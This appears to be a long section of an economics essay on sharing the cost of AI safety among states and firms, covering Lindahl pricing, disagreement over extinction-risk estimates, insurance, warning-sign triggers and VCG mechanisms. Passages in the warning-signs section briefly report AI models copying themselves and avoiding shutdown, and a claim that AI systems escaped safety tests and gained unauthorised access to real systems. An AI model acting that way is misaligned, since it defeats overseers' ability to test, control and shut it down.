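A state's stake may already include the losses of a firm's shareholders. Suppose Firm F's shareholders all live in State B, whose $500bn stake includes their $100bn of shares. Counting the shares only under Firm F lowers State B's stake to $400bn and its k from 5 to 4, so the efficient budget falls from $20bn to $19bn. Counting them only under State B removes Firm F from the calculation and lowers the budget to $18bn. The two budgets differ because Firm F estimates the risk at 2% and State B at 1%.

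The same mistake can occur when a state's stake consists only of deaths. Pega and colleagues explain that the value of a statistical life includes the income a person would have earned as well as the less tangible value of being alive. Adding the shares of people who would die may therefore count part of their future consumption twice.

Damages cause another kind of double counting. If Firm F pays its victims $1bn, the harm they suffered is a loss to society, but the payment only moves money from the firm to them. Likewise, when customers leave Firm F for a competitor, the competitor gains much of what Firm F loses. A firm's private stake shows what it might willingly pay for safety, but adding all of it to the states' benefits would make the budget too large. If every affected state is already a member, an organiser could leave firms out of the benefit calculation and charge them on other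 grounds, such as the risk they create.

### Asking the public

A government could also ask its citizens directly how much they value AI safety. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a survey experiment on AI regulation in seven countries. They used a conjoint design, in which people choose between policy packages that differ in several ways, so researchers can work out how much each feature matters. Respondents generally put safety ahead of innovation, but the survey didn't measure how much they would pay for it.

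No published survey seems to have asked people how much they would pay to reduce AI risk. A conjoint survey could do so by asking respondents to choose between packages that differ in yearly tax and in how much they cut the risk. If the survey didn't tell respondents how large the risk was, their answers would reflect both what they had to lose and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. This would be an advantage for Lindahl pricing, because k combines the same two things.

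Such answers might still be unreliable. Chevalier worries that the public has trouble judging small probabilities, especially when experts disagree as much as they do about AI. Scaling up people's answers about small risks also probably overstates what they would pay to remove larger ones. At $10m per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's average income in the United States. People can't pay that as easily as the few hundred dollars in an ordinary survey.

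### Future generations and attitudes to risk

Jones's baseline counts only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size, whose lives are worth twice as much because they are just beginning, triples the value of avoiding extinction. Optimal spending in the model then rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. With consistent units, optimal spending rises from zero to about 2.7 percent of GDP.

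If all four economies gave future people the same extra weight, the budget would grow but the shares would stay the same. If only the EU did, its share would rise from 28 to 54 percent, even though the spending would protect everyone's descendants.

How quickly a state discounts the future also affects the value it places on AI safety, especially if the danger is distant. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a planner acting for society, who would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. That result depends little on the discount rate, but the value of avoiding extinction a century from now depends on it much more. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a benefit 50 years away gets less than a quarter of the weight it gets at 1%. Two states with the same population and income could therefore have very different Lindahl shares.

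Whether people would accept dangerous AI in exchange for faster growth depends heavily on how risk-averse they are. In Jones's slides, AI raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People with low risk aversion would accept a 33% chance of extinction, while more risk-averse people would accept 2% or less, because once they are well off, they gain little from consuming more and would rather live longer. If AI also halved death rates from other causes, even quite risk-averse people would accept a 25% chance of extinction.

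Risk aversion has a much smaller effect on safety spending once the value of life is fixed. Jones uses a risk-aversion parameter of 2. Solving the same equation with a parameter of 1 raises optimal spending only from 15.8 to about 18 percent of GDP.

The shares are far more sensitive because, in the standard theory that Lashkari sets out, the same parameter largely determines how fast the value of life rises with income. A parameter of 1 roughly matches the scaling in the table. With a parameter of 2, a country with half another's income has a quarter of its value of life. The US share would rise from 40% to 67%, and India's would fall to less than 1%. An Indian life would be valued at about $12,600, less than five years' income. Pega and colleagues set a minimum of 20 years' income, and the studies Lashkari cites find that the value of life rises no faster than income, so a parameter of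 2 is a poor basis for dividing costs between rich and poor countries.

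## When states and firms disagree about the risk

An actor's k is its stake multiplied by its perceived risk, so it can be low because the actor has little to lose or because it thinks the risk is small. Lindahl's rule gives low bills to both State C, which thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely but has only $30bn to lose, and State B, which has $500bn to lose but puts the risk at 1%.

State C's low bill is easy to defend to anyone who accepts the benefit principle, because the programme has less to protect there. State B's low bill, however, depends on its belief that the risk is low. If the true risk is 5% for everyone, State B gets five times as much from the programme as State A does and pays half as much. The effect of beliefs is even clearer with State A and Firm F, which each have $100bn at stake. State A pays 50% of the cost and the firm pays 10%, only because State A puts the risk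 at 10% and the firm puts it at 2%.

In the example, State B's scepticism shrinks the budget but doesn't raise anyone else's bill, since each actor pays its own k whatever the others believe. If State B raised its estimate to 5%, it would pay $25bn instead of $5bn, and the budget would rise from $20bn to $40bn.

There are still good reasons to let State B use its own estimate. It has to agree to its share, and it will judge any offer by what it believes. Its estimate could also be right. If the risk is 1%, the efficient budget is only $7.3bn, and the other three are asking for far too much. State B might also understate the risk on purpose, but an honest mistake has the same effect on the shares.

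### One estimate for everyone

Suppose all four actors adopt the same probability, p. State A's k is then 100p, State B's is 500p, State C's is 30p and Firm F's is 100p, which add up to 730p. State A's share is

100p / 730p = 100/730 = 13.7%

The p cancels out, so the shares depend only on the stakes. State B pays 68.5%, State C pays 4.1% and Firm F pays 13.7%, whether the common figure is 1% or 10%. The figure does set the budget, which is 730p. The payments in billions of dollars are:

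| Risk used | Budget | State A | State B | State C | Firm F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each actor's own | 20 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1% for all | 7.3 | 1 | 5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2% for all | 14.6 | 2 | 10 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 5% for all | 36.5 | 5 | 25 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10% for all | 73 | 10 | 50 | 3 | 10 |

The probability cancels out only if the catastrophe is equally likely to reach everyone. If a pathogen would spread more easily in State C, that state's probability really is higher and has to stay in the calculation.

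At a common risk estimate of 5%, State B's bill is $25bn. State B puts the risk at 1%, which makes its expected loss $5bn (1% of $500bn). Even perfect safety would be worth no more than that to it, so it will refuse to pay. Firm F has the same objection, because its bill is $5bn and it expects to lose only $2bn.

State A and State C have the opposite complaint. At these shares, each actor wants the budget implied by its own estimate: $73bn for State A and State C, $14.6bn for Firm F and $7.3bn for State B. Lindahl's procedure adjusted the shares for the disagreement about risk, so that all four wanted the same budget. When shares are based on stakes instead, that disagreement becomes a dispute about the size of the budget.

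Compensation doesn't solve this problem. By the actors' own estimates, raising the budget from the voluntary $10bn to $36.5bn would bring them $25.9bn in benefits and cost $26.5bn, so no set of side payments could satisfy all four. Under the more believable formula, the budget would be about $13bn and compensation would be barely possible, but compensation would bring State B's share of the cost back down to about 27%, close to where it started.

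### How far apart the estimates are

Real estimates of the risk vary more widely than the example's 1% to 10%. In the 2023 survey that Jones cites, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that three of the survey's four questions about such outcomes had the same median, so the wording explains little of the spread.

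Forecasting tournaments show large gaps between groups as well as between individuals. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, including specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that AI experts put the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

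If two states had identical stakes, but one believed the experts and the other the superforecasters, the first would pay 89% of a joint budget and the second 11%.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of more than 300 AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, collected in May and June 2026, of the chance that by 2100 AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. So states and firms may disagree about the risk partly because they disagree about how fast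 AI is improving.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher figures for a much shorter period. In late 2025, they ran a Delphi study with 272 experts, who answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more if nobody took further precautions. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, had the highest estimate, at 21.5%.

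| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel experts, slow progress, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (median) |
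| Panel experts, rapid progress, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% (median) |
| 272 experts in the Delphi study, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The last row looks alarming next to the others mainly because Saeri and colleagues used a lower threshold for catastrophe: more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in losses or severe intangible harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. They also warn that their percentages summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies.

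In Lindahl pricing, the probability and the stake must refer to the same event. A state that multiplied the 21.5% chance of a $100bn loss by what it would lose in human extinction would get a meaningless k. Some apparent disagreement about risk would disappear if the parties first agreed on what they were insuring against.

Well-known individuals differ even more than the groups do. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists guesses that run from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. These people are a poor sample because they are prominent partly for their striking views. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the few powerful voices that dominate public debate represented the field. The researchers held diverse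 views and were more positive than the public about AI's benefits.

### What governments and laboratories say

Governments rarely publish a probability, so we have to guess their perceived risk from their statements and actions. In September 2026, the European Commission and leaders and ministers of 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the call.

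A government can worry about AI and still refuse to sign because it expects to lose more from the rules than its rivals would. The missing signatures therefore don't show that governments think the risk is low. Britain's prime minister said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement. The US government had ordered in June that no foreign national should have access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which suggests that it does not consider AI harmless.

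In September 2026, several heads of AI companies publicly called for slower development, citing loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism (Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, 2026, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). If Firm F adopted his estimate instead of 2%, it would pay between $10bn and $25bn instead of $2bn.

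Lindahl's rule would therefore charge a worried laboratory many times more than a complacent one of the same size. This seems backwards, since the complacent laboratory is probably more dangerous. The experts in the Delphi study also thought that AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies were most responsible for dealing with the risks, and that users and the general public were most vulnerable to them.

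### Why forecasters fail to converge

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's mind during four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. This suggests that the disagreement didn't come from ignorance of the other side's arguments, because discussion would then have reduced it.

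The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version, reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical" participants read, made forecasts and argued. At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap's persistence is more informative than its size. The gap remained even though the median sceptic had put in 80 hours of work and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well.

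The concerned group and the sceptics agreed that AI was about 90% likely to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, including major falls in population or well-being, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. They differed most on timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

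A state that expects the danger in four centuries has little reason to pay for safety now, even if it accepts most of the argument. The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group began by observing that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

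Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar split in a survey of 111 AI experts. In one cluster of beliefs, AI is a tool that people can control or switch off, and in the other it is an agent that may resist them. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety, so Field suggests starting by explaining these concepts better.

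That looks optimistic given the adversarial collaboration, in which the sceptics learned the arguments and stayed sceptical. The causation behind Field's correlation could also run the other way, since people who think a risk is negligible don't usually read much about it. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. There is still some hope for a shared budget, because over three-quarters of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought that others overstate those risks.

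Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, which is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Weighing the evidence impartially should have moved them towards each other. The bias would be stronger on questions about 2100, where forecasters will never be confronted with the answer. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

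Track records don't show whom to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, and experts and superforecasters did equally well. Both groups underestimated AI progress. They may also have underestimated the danger, since the 2026 panel thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely as slow progress would.

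Even if experts agreed perfectly, a lot of doubt would remain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes only about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Whether belief-based shares are efficient

By the usual standard, an outcome is efficient if no other would suit everyone better. This works well when people differ only in what they want. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, object that it works less well when people hold different beliefs, because "tastes cannot be wrong" and beliefs can. Two people who trade because one likes apples and the other likes pears both gain. But if they trade because one expects a share price to rise and the other expects it to fall, at least one of them is mistaken.

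Mongin (2016) used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on what to do only because they disagree about the facts. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two countries that both want a war because each is confident of winning. Their agreement is not evidence that the war is a good idea.

The unanimous support for $20bn in the four-actor example is spurious in this sense. At the shares of 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent, State A wants $20bn only because it puts the risk at 10%, and State B only because it puts the risk at 1%. If all four put the risk at 5%, State A and State C would want $10bn at the same shares, Firm F $50bn and State B $100bn. No single probability would make all four want $20bn at those shares.

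The agreement can still be worthwhile. A safety programme could turn out to be good for everyone, whereas a war between two overconfident countries can't go as both expect. Gilboa and colleagues propose a test that distinguishes the two cases. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and there is a single belief under which everyone would gain, even if nobody holds that belief.

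In the earlier arrangement, State A pays for the first $10bn and Lindahl shares apply only to the rest. All four gain by their own estimates, and all four would also gain under any shared estimate above about 7.2%, so the arrangement passes. Any deal in which everyone pays a fixed sum for more safety will pass if everyone wants it. A higher risk makes safety more valuable to all of them, so the highest estimate in the group can always serve as the shared belief.

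Now suppose that, instead of paying its $2.5bn, State B offers to pay State A $50bn if a catastrophe happens. State B thinks this promise will cost it $0.5bn on average, and State A thinks it is worth $5bn, so both prefer it. But the promise is a bet and fails the test, because State A would lose by the change under any shared estimate of the risk below 5%, and State B would lose under any estimate above that.

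The ordinary standard of efficiency becomes odd when beliefs differ, because the Lindahl outcome doesn't meet it until the actors have made all the bets they want to make with one another. If they can't bet, no other budget and division would please all four better by their own estimates, so the Lindahl outcome is efficient both by the ordinary standard and by the one Gilboa and colleagues prefer. But that second standard makes it harder for one outcome to beat another, so many other outcomes count as efficient too.

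Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) set a stricter test in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, which requires everyone to gain according to each party's belief. The arrangement that passed the other test fails this one because, if State B is right that the risk is 1%, State A is paying an extra $5bn for protection worth about $0.7bn. Under this test, a committed sceptic can prevent almost any safety spending from counting as an improvement, even if the sceptic is happy to take part.

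Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, judge an outcome by every belief that lies between those of the parties. They call it efficient or inefficient only if that holds under all of these beliefs. In the example, the beliefs run from 1% to 10%, so the efficient budget ranges from $7.3bn to $73bn. A budget of $20bn is efficient only if the risk is about 2.7%, so the criterion doesn't classify it as either efficient or inefficient. The same is true of the voluntary budget of $10bn, which would be efficient at a risk of about 1.4%. The criterion could rule out a budget of $5bn or $100bn, but it can't show that the four actors should cooperate.

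A belief-based Lindahl outcome is thus efficient only by the parties' own estimates, and the budget may still be several times too large or too small. All these tests also assume that each party has a definite probability in mind, which few governments have. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for parties without a definite probability.

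### A scientific panel's estimate

An obvious remedy is to have a panel of scientists supply one risk estimate for everyone. This is attractive because any common estimate cancels out of the shares, so the panel could settle them without getting the risk right. Its estimate would need to be roughly right only for setting the total to be shared.

The United Nations already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which presented its first assessment in Geneva in July 2026 at a meeting of 170 countries. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the discussions on safe AI there, complain that scientists and diplomats still work separately. They want a formal channel for bringing the panel's evidence into the negotiations before the next meeting in May 2027. They also propose a trust fund, like the one for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so that poorer countries can take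 part.

The panel would have to choose how to combine many opinions into one number. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which would give budgets of $36.5bn and $118bn with the stakes in the example. The panel's membership would affect the budget even more. A panel that agreed with the tournament's AI experts would recommend about $22bn, and one that agreed with the superforecasters would recommend less than $3bn. Every extra percentage point would cost State B $5bn and State C $0.3bn, so the two states would have very different financial stakes in who sat on the panel.

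Kauk concludes that language models' estimates of the risk are unlikely to be independent judgments, so asking an AI system would probably not give states and firms a neutral figure. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 models, which gave a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed much more closely than human experts have, but they probably repeat what people have written, including the results of earlier surveys. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. More expensive models also gave higher figures, so the choice of model would affect the bill.

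Whatever number the panel chose, State B would still compare its bill with its own estimate. The panel would have to persuade State B, and the tournament and the adversarial collaboration suggest that this is difficult. Governments may be easier to persuade than those participants, many of whom had spent years forming their views. A government that has never settled on a figure might well accept a respectable one, though it is less likely to if that means paying $25bn.

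Mongin's earlier impossibility results suggest a further drawback to applying the panel's probability to everyone. When people differ in both their values and their beliefs, there is generally no way to combine them into a single consistent ranking that preserves everything they all agree on. The organiser will therefore sometimes have to overrule a choice that every member supports.

### Bets and insurance

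People who disagree about a probability can bet on it, and states could do something similar with insurance. Suppose State B insures State A's whole $100bn stake for a premium of $5bn. State B expects to pay out $1bn and make $4bn. State A thinks the policy is worth $10bn, so by its own estimate it gains $5bn. State B would then lose money if its confidence turned out to be misplaced.

If the catastrophe is human extinction, though, nobody is left to pay or to collect, so State A would give up $5bn for a promise that is worthless in the cases it fears most. A catastrophe short of extinction could still bankrupt State B, the insurer, because it would lose $500bn of its own just when it had to pay State A.

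Insurance could also reduce safety spending. Once State A is fully insured, it no longer bears any loss, so its k falls from 10 to 0. State B's stake rises to $600bn, but at a perceived risk of 1% this raises its k only from 5 to 6. The efficient budget based on the actors' own estimates falls from $20bn to $11bn, because the policy has moved the stake to the state that perceives less risk. State A also pays the premium to State B years before any payout, when State A would most like to spend the money on research.

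Reversing the order of payments solves the problem of collecting. State B could pay State A $10bn now, and State A could repay it with something extra if no catastrophe has happened by an agreed date. Ignoring interest, State B would want at least $10.1bn back, and State A would agree to pay up to about $11.1bn. The bet is a loan at a slightly favourable rate, so a state that can already borrow cheaply gains little from it. State A would also have to repay the money if its own safety work had prevented the catastrophe.

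Bets and insurance work better for smaller disasters, but the parties disagree less about those. In its 2026 survey, the institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100bn of damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the general public at 35%. Insurance for such events may be useful, but it does little to settle the disagreement about extinction.

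### Contributions that rise with warning signs

Alternatively, each actor could pay according to its current beliefs about the risk and agree to pay more if certain warning signs appear. A sceptic can sign such an agreement expecting to pay little extra, because it doesn't expect the signs to appear.

Suppose the sign is a finding by independent testers that AI models can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Suppose also that everyone agrees the testers would find this in 90% of the cases where a catastrophe is coming and 10% of the cases where it isn't. If the sign appeared, State B's estimate would rise from 1% to about 8%, and its k from 5 to about 42. If it didn't appear, its k would fall to about 0.6. State B thinks the sign has an 11% chance of appearing, so by its own estimate, its average bill would still be $5bn if it promised to pay its k in either case.

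The sign would also bring the shares closer to the stakes. State A's share would fall from 50% to about 41%, even though its estimate of the risk would rise to 50%, and State B's share would rise from 25% to about 34%. State B would have less reason to break its promise than to ignore a panel, because by then it would believe the danger was real. It might still prefer to let the others pay.

Actual warning signs are probably much less informative than this one. The adversarial collaboration searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. But the Forecasting Research Institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage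 point out of 20. The two groups also found different questions informative, with sceptics caring more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, and the concerned group caring more about progress in alignment research. An agreement might therefore need a separate list of warning signs for each party.

However, contingent contributions require only that the sceptics' estimate of the risk rise enough to justify a larger payment, even if the groups still disagree. Many sceptics in the study said that real demonstrations would change their minds, although theoretical arguments had not.

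The parties would also have to define the signs precisely, because a state with $37bn at stake would argue for a long time over a borderline case. The 2026 panel forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to the two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

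Governments have begun to consider something along these lines. The September statement suggested an international body that would bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. It also claimed that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, events that some sceptics would once have named as warning signs. States that want to use such events as triggers would have to choose them soon, before more of them happen. They would also have to choose early signs, because researchers must still be hired once the money arrives, and their work may come too late to help.

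## Getting truthful reports of what safety is worth

Lindahl's procedure relies on each party saying honestly how much safety it wants at each share of the cost. A party that expects to pay in proportion to its answer has a reason to lie. *Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2025) quotes Paul Samuelson's 1954 objection that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", by pretending to care less about the good than he does. Samuelson thought Wicksell had sensed this problem and that Lindahl perhaps hadn't fully appreciated it.

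### Why each actor would understate its k

Suppose the organiser knows everything about the four-actor example except the four ks. It asks each actor for its k, sets the budget equal to the total, and bills each actor the amount it reported. If all four tell the truth, the result is the Lindahl outcome.

But every extra billion in State B's report adds $1bn to its bill and $1bn to the budget, just as a donation would. The scheme is therefore equivalent to the voluntary contribution game. Reporting zero has the same effect as staying out while the others go ahead, which every actor would prefer if the others reported honestly. But the others wouldn't report honestly, and the only stable set of reports is $10bn from State A and zero from everyone else. The budget is then $10bn, the same as with no scheme.

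The match is exact only with the logarithm. Under the more believable formula, where each $1bn removes a tenth of the remaining risk, State A would report a k of about 9.3, State B about 2.7, and the other two almost nothing. The budget would be about $2.3bn, which is a third of the efficient $7bn but well above the $0.5bn that State A would spend alone. The scheme can therefore be better than no scheme even when states report falsely.

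An actor can lower its k by understating either its stake or its perceived risk. Other governments can roughly check a stake against population and income figures, but they can't check a belief. State A could halve its bill by claiming to put the risk at 5% instead of 10%, and nobody could prove the claim insincere, because honest experts disagree by far more than that. Its officials wouldn't even have to lie if they appointed sceptical advisers and repeated what they were told. If a state told the organiser that AI attacks on power grids were unlikely while spending heavily to protect its own, that might suggest that it was understating the risk, but it could also be protecting the grid for other reasons.

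### Charging each party for its effect on the others

The best-known remedy is the VCG mechanism, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. It charges each party the cost that its report imposes on everyone else. A party's report can therefore change what the group decides, but not the price that party pays for any given decision.

Delacrétaz and colleagues give an example in which Erik can write a paper at a cost of 4. The paper is worth 3 to Paul and 2 to William, so it is worth writing. Without Paul, William's 2 would fall 2 short of the cost. Paul's presence imposes that shortfall on the others, so he pays 2. By the same reasoning, William pays 4 − 3 = 1.

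Paul can't gain by lying. If he reports 2 or more, the paper gets written and he pays 2. If he reports less, the paper doesn't get written, and he misses out on something worth 3 to him that he could have had for 2. Lying can't help him whatever William's value is, even if William lies about it, because Paul's charge depends on William's report and not on his own.

The drawback is that Paul and William together pay 3 for a paper that costs 4. The shortfall can be much larger with more parties. In the four-actor example, the other three would choose a budget of $10bn without State A. Moving from there to $20bn costs them about $3.1bn more than it is worth to them, so State A's VCG charge is about $3.1bn. The four charges total $4.1bn, leaving $15.9bn of the $20bn unpaid. Under the more believable formula, the charges would cover about a third of the cost.

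An organiser can avoid the deficit by giving each party a fixed share of the cost, then charging extra only to parties whose reports change the decision. Suppose each of the four parties has a fixed share of 25%. Without State A, the others would choose a budget of $13.3bn, so State A pays an extra $0.95bn for raising it to $20bn. Without State B, they would still choose exactly $20bn, so State B pays nothing extra. State C and Firm F pay extra because their reports lower the budget.

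| Payment ($bn, rounded) | State A | State B | State C | Firm F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindahl | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| VCG | 3.07 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 4.09 |
| VCG with equal fixed shares | 5.95 | 5.00 | 5.13 | 5.28 | 21.35 |

This version collects $1.35bn too much. The organiser can't refund the surplus to the parties, because they would then adjust their reports to get a bigger refund. It would have to give the money to somebody outside the scheme. Firm F pays over two and a half times its Lindahl payment and would refuse if it could. With fixed shares of 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent, no report would change the decision and there would be no extra charges, but an organiser who knew those shares in advance wouldn't need to ask for reports.

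Both versions fail if parties collude. If Paul and William secretly agree to claim that the paper is worth 4 to each of them, either claim alone justifies writing it. Neither then imposes any cost on the other, so both get the paper for free.

### VCG charges are the lowest Lindahl prices

Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that each party's VCG charge is the lowest Lindahl price it could face. In their example, Lindahl prices must leave both readers willing to buy and Erik willing to write, so Paul can pay at most 3, William can pay at most 2, and together they must pay at least 4. The lowest Lindahl prices, and therefore the VCG charges, are 2 for Paul (when William pays his full 2) and 1 for William (when Paul pays his full 3).

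The theorem also explains the deficit. To get a party to report honestly, the organiser has to offer that party its best possible Lindahl price. But Paul's best price depends on William paying a lot, and vice versa, so they can't both get their best price and still cover the cost. If Erik's cost is private too, he must receive 5, the most the two readers would pay together, or he will exaggerate his cost. That raises the deficit from 1 to 2. If all parties are to report honestly, the deficit disappears only when there is a single possible set of Lindahl payments.

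The four-actor example seems to meet that condition only because each actor's price per dollar is held constant across the whole budget, which makes its Lindahl shares unique. Delacrétaz and colleagues let prices vary freely with the amount, much as Anich and Van Essen do with their price schedules, and many sets of payments then support a budget of $20bn. State A's lowest payment among these is $3.07bn. Requiring a constant price per dollar raises its payment to $10bn, well above the charge that would lead it to report truthfully.

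### What no scheme can do

A better rule can't remove the problem entirely. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no rule can always make honesty each party's best strategy, produce an efficient decision, and balance the budget. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, proves a similar result under a weaker honesty requirement for schemes that treat all parties alike.

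Suppose a programme costs $12bn and is worth $11bn to each of two states and nothing to a third.

- If all three valued it at $11bn, equal treatment would mean that each paid $4bn. When the other two report $11bn, the programme goes ahead whatever the third state reports. Its payment therefore can't depend on its report, or it would choose the cheapest one. So it pays $4bn even if it values the programme at zero.
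- Each of the other two could claim a value of only $2bn, and the programme would still go ahead because 11 + 2 is more than 12. A state that really valued it at $2bn couldn't be charged more than that, or it would report zero and stop the programme. To keep the $11bn states honest, the organiser can't charge them more than $2bn either.

The three payments come to at most $8bn, which is $4bn short.

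This argument doesn't assume that any state is free to leave, and the third state pays $4bn for something it doesn't want. If every state also has to be willing to take part, even a weaker guarantee of honesty becomes too expensive. For example, a scheme by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet charges each party for the average effect of its report instead of the actual effect. It balances the budget, and honesty is each party's best strategy as long as the others are honest. But Hellwig points out that while parties would accept the scheme before learning how much they value the good, some would refuse afterwards. He traces this result to Güth and Hellwig's *The Private Supply of a Public Good* (1986).

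States might therefore agree on a rule now for dangers that none of them has yet assessed, though it is probably too late to do so for dangers they already have views on. The scheme also requires the organiser to know what probability each party assigns to every valuation the others might hold, which Hellwig considers highly implausible.

Larger groups make agreement harder. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each party's valuation is private and independent of the others'. As the number of parties grows, the probability that they approve an efficient proposal falls to zero. In a large group, one party's report rarely decides the outcome, so each can understate its valuation at little risk.

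If parties can be made to pay, having many of them helps instead. Hellwig shows that the surplus from the version with fixed equal shares shrinks towards zero as the group grows, because one party's report rarely changes the decision in a large group. A government could use such a scheme among hundreds of domestic firms. A treaty between a few powerful states has too few members for the surplus to become negligible, and nobody to make them pay.

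Valuations of AI safety aren't independent, since they all depend partly on how dangerous AI is. Hellwig's model includes a shared unknown of this kind. In theory, an organiser could use one party's report to judge how plausible another's is, and rewards and penalties based on such comparisons can often make honest participation affordable. But these schemes are very sensitive to what the organiser assumes about each party's beliefs, and they would penalise an honest sceptic like State B for disagreeing with everyone else.

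### Who could cover the deficit

Hellwig notes that a scheme that is efficient, honest and voluntary can work if an outside party covers its deficit. Within a country, the treasury can do this out of general taxes, but countries have no treasury above them. International development banks are not outside parties, because they get their capital from the same governments that would be making the reports. Philanthropists could be, but the largest AI safety funder expected to commit a little over $1bn in 2026, and the deficit in the example is $15.9bn.

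State A might offer to cover the gap because it cares most. It would then pay $19bn of the $20bn, and since a higher budget would also widen the gap, it would have a new reason to understate its k.

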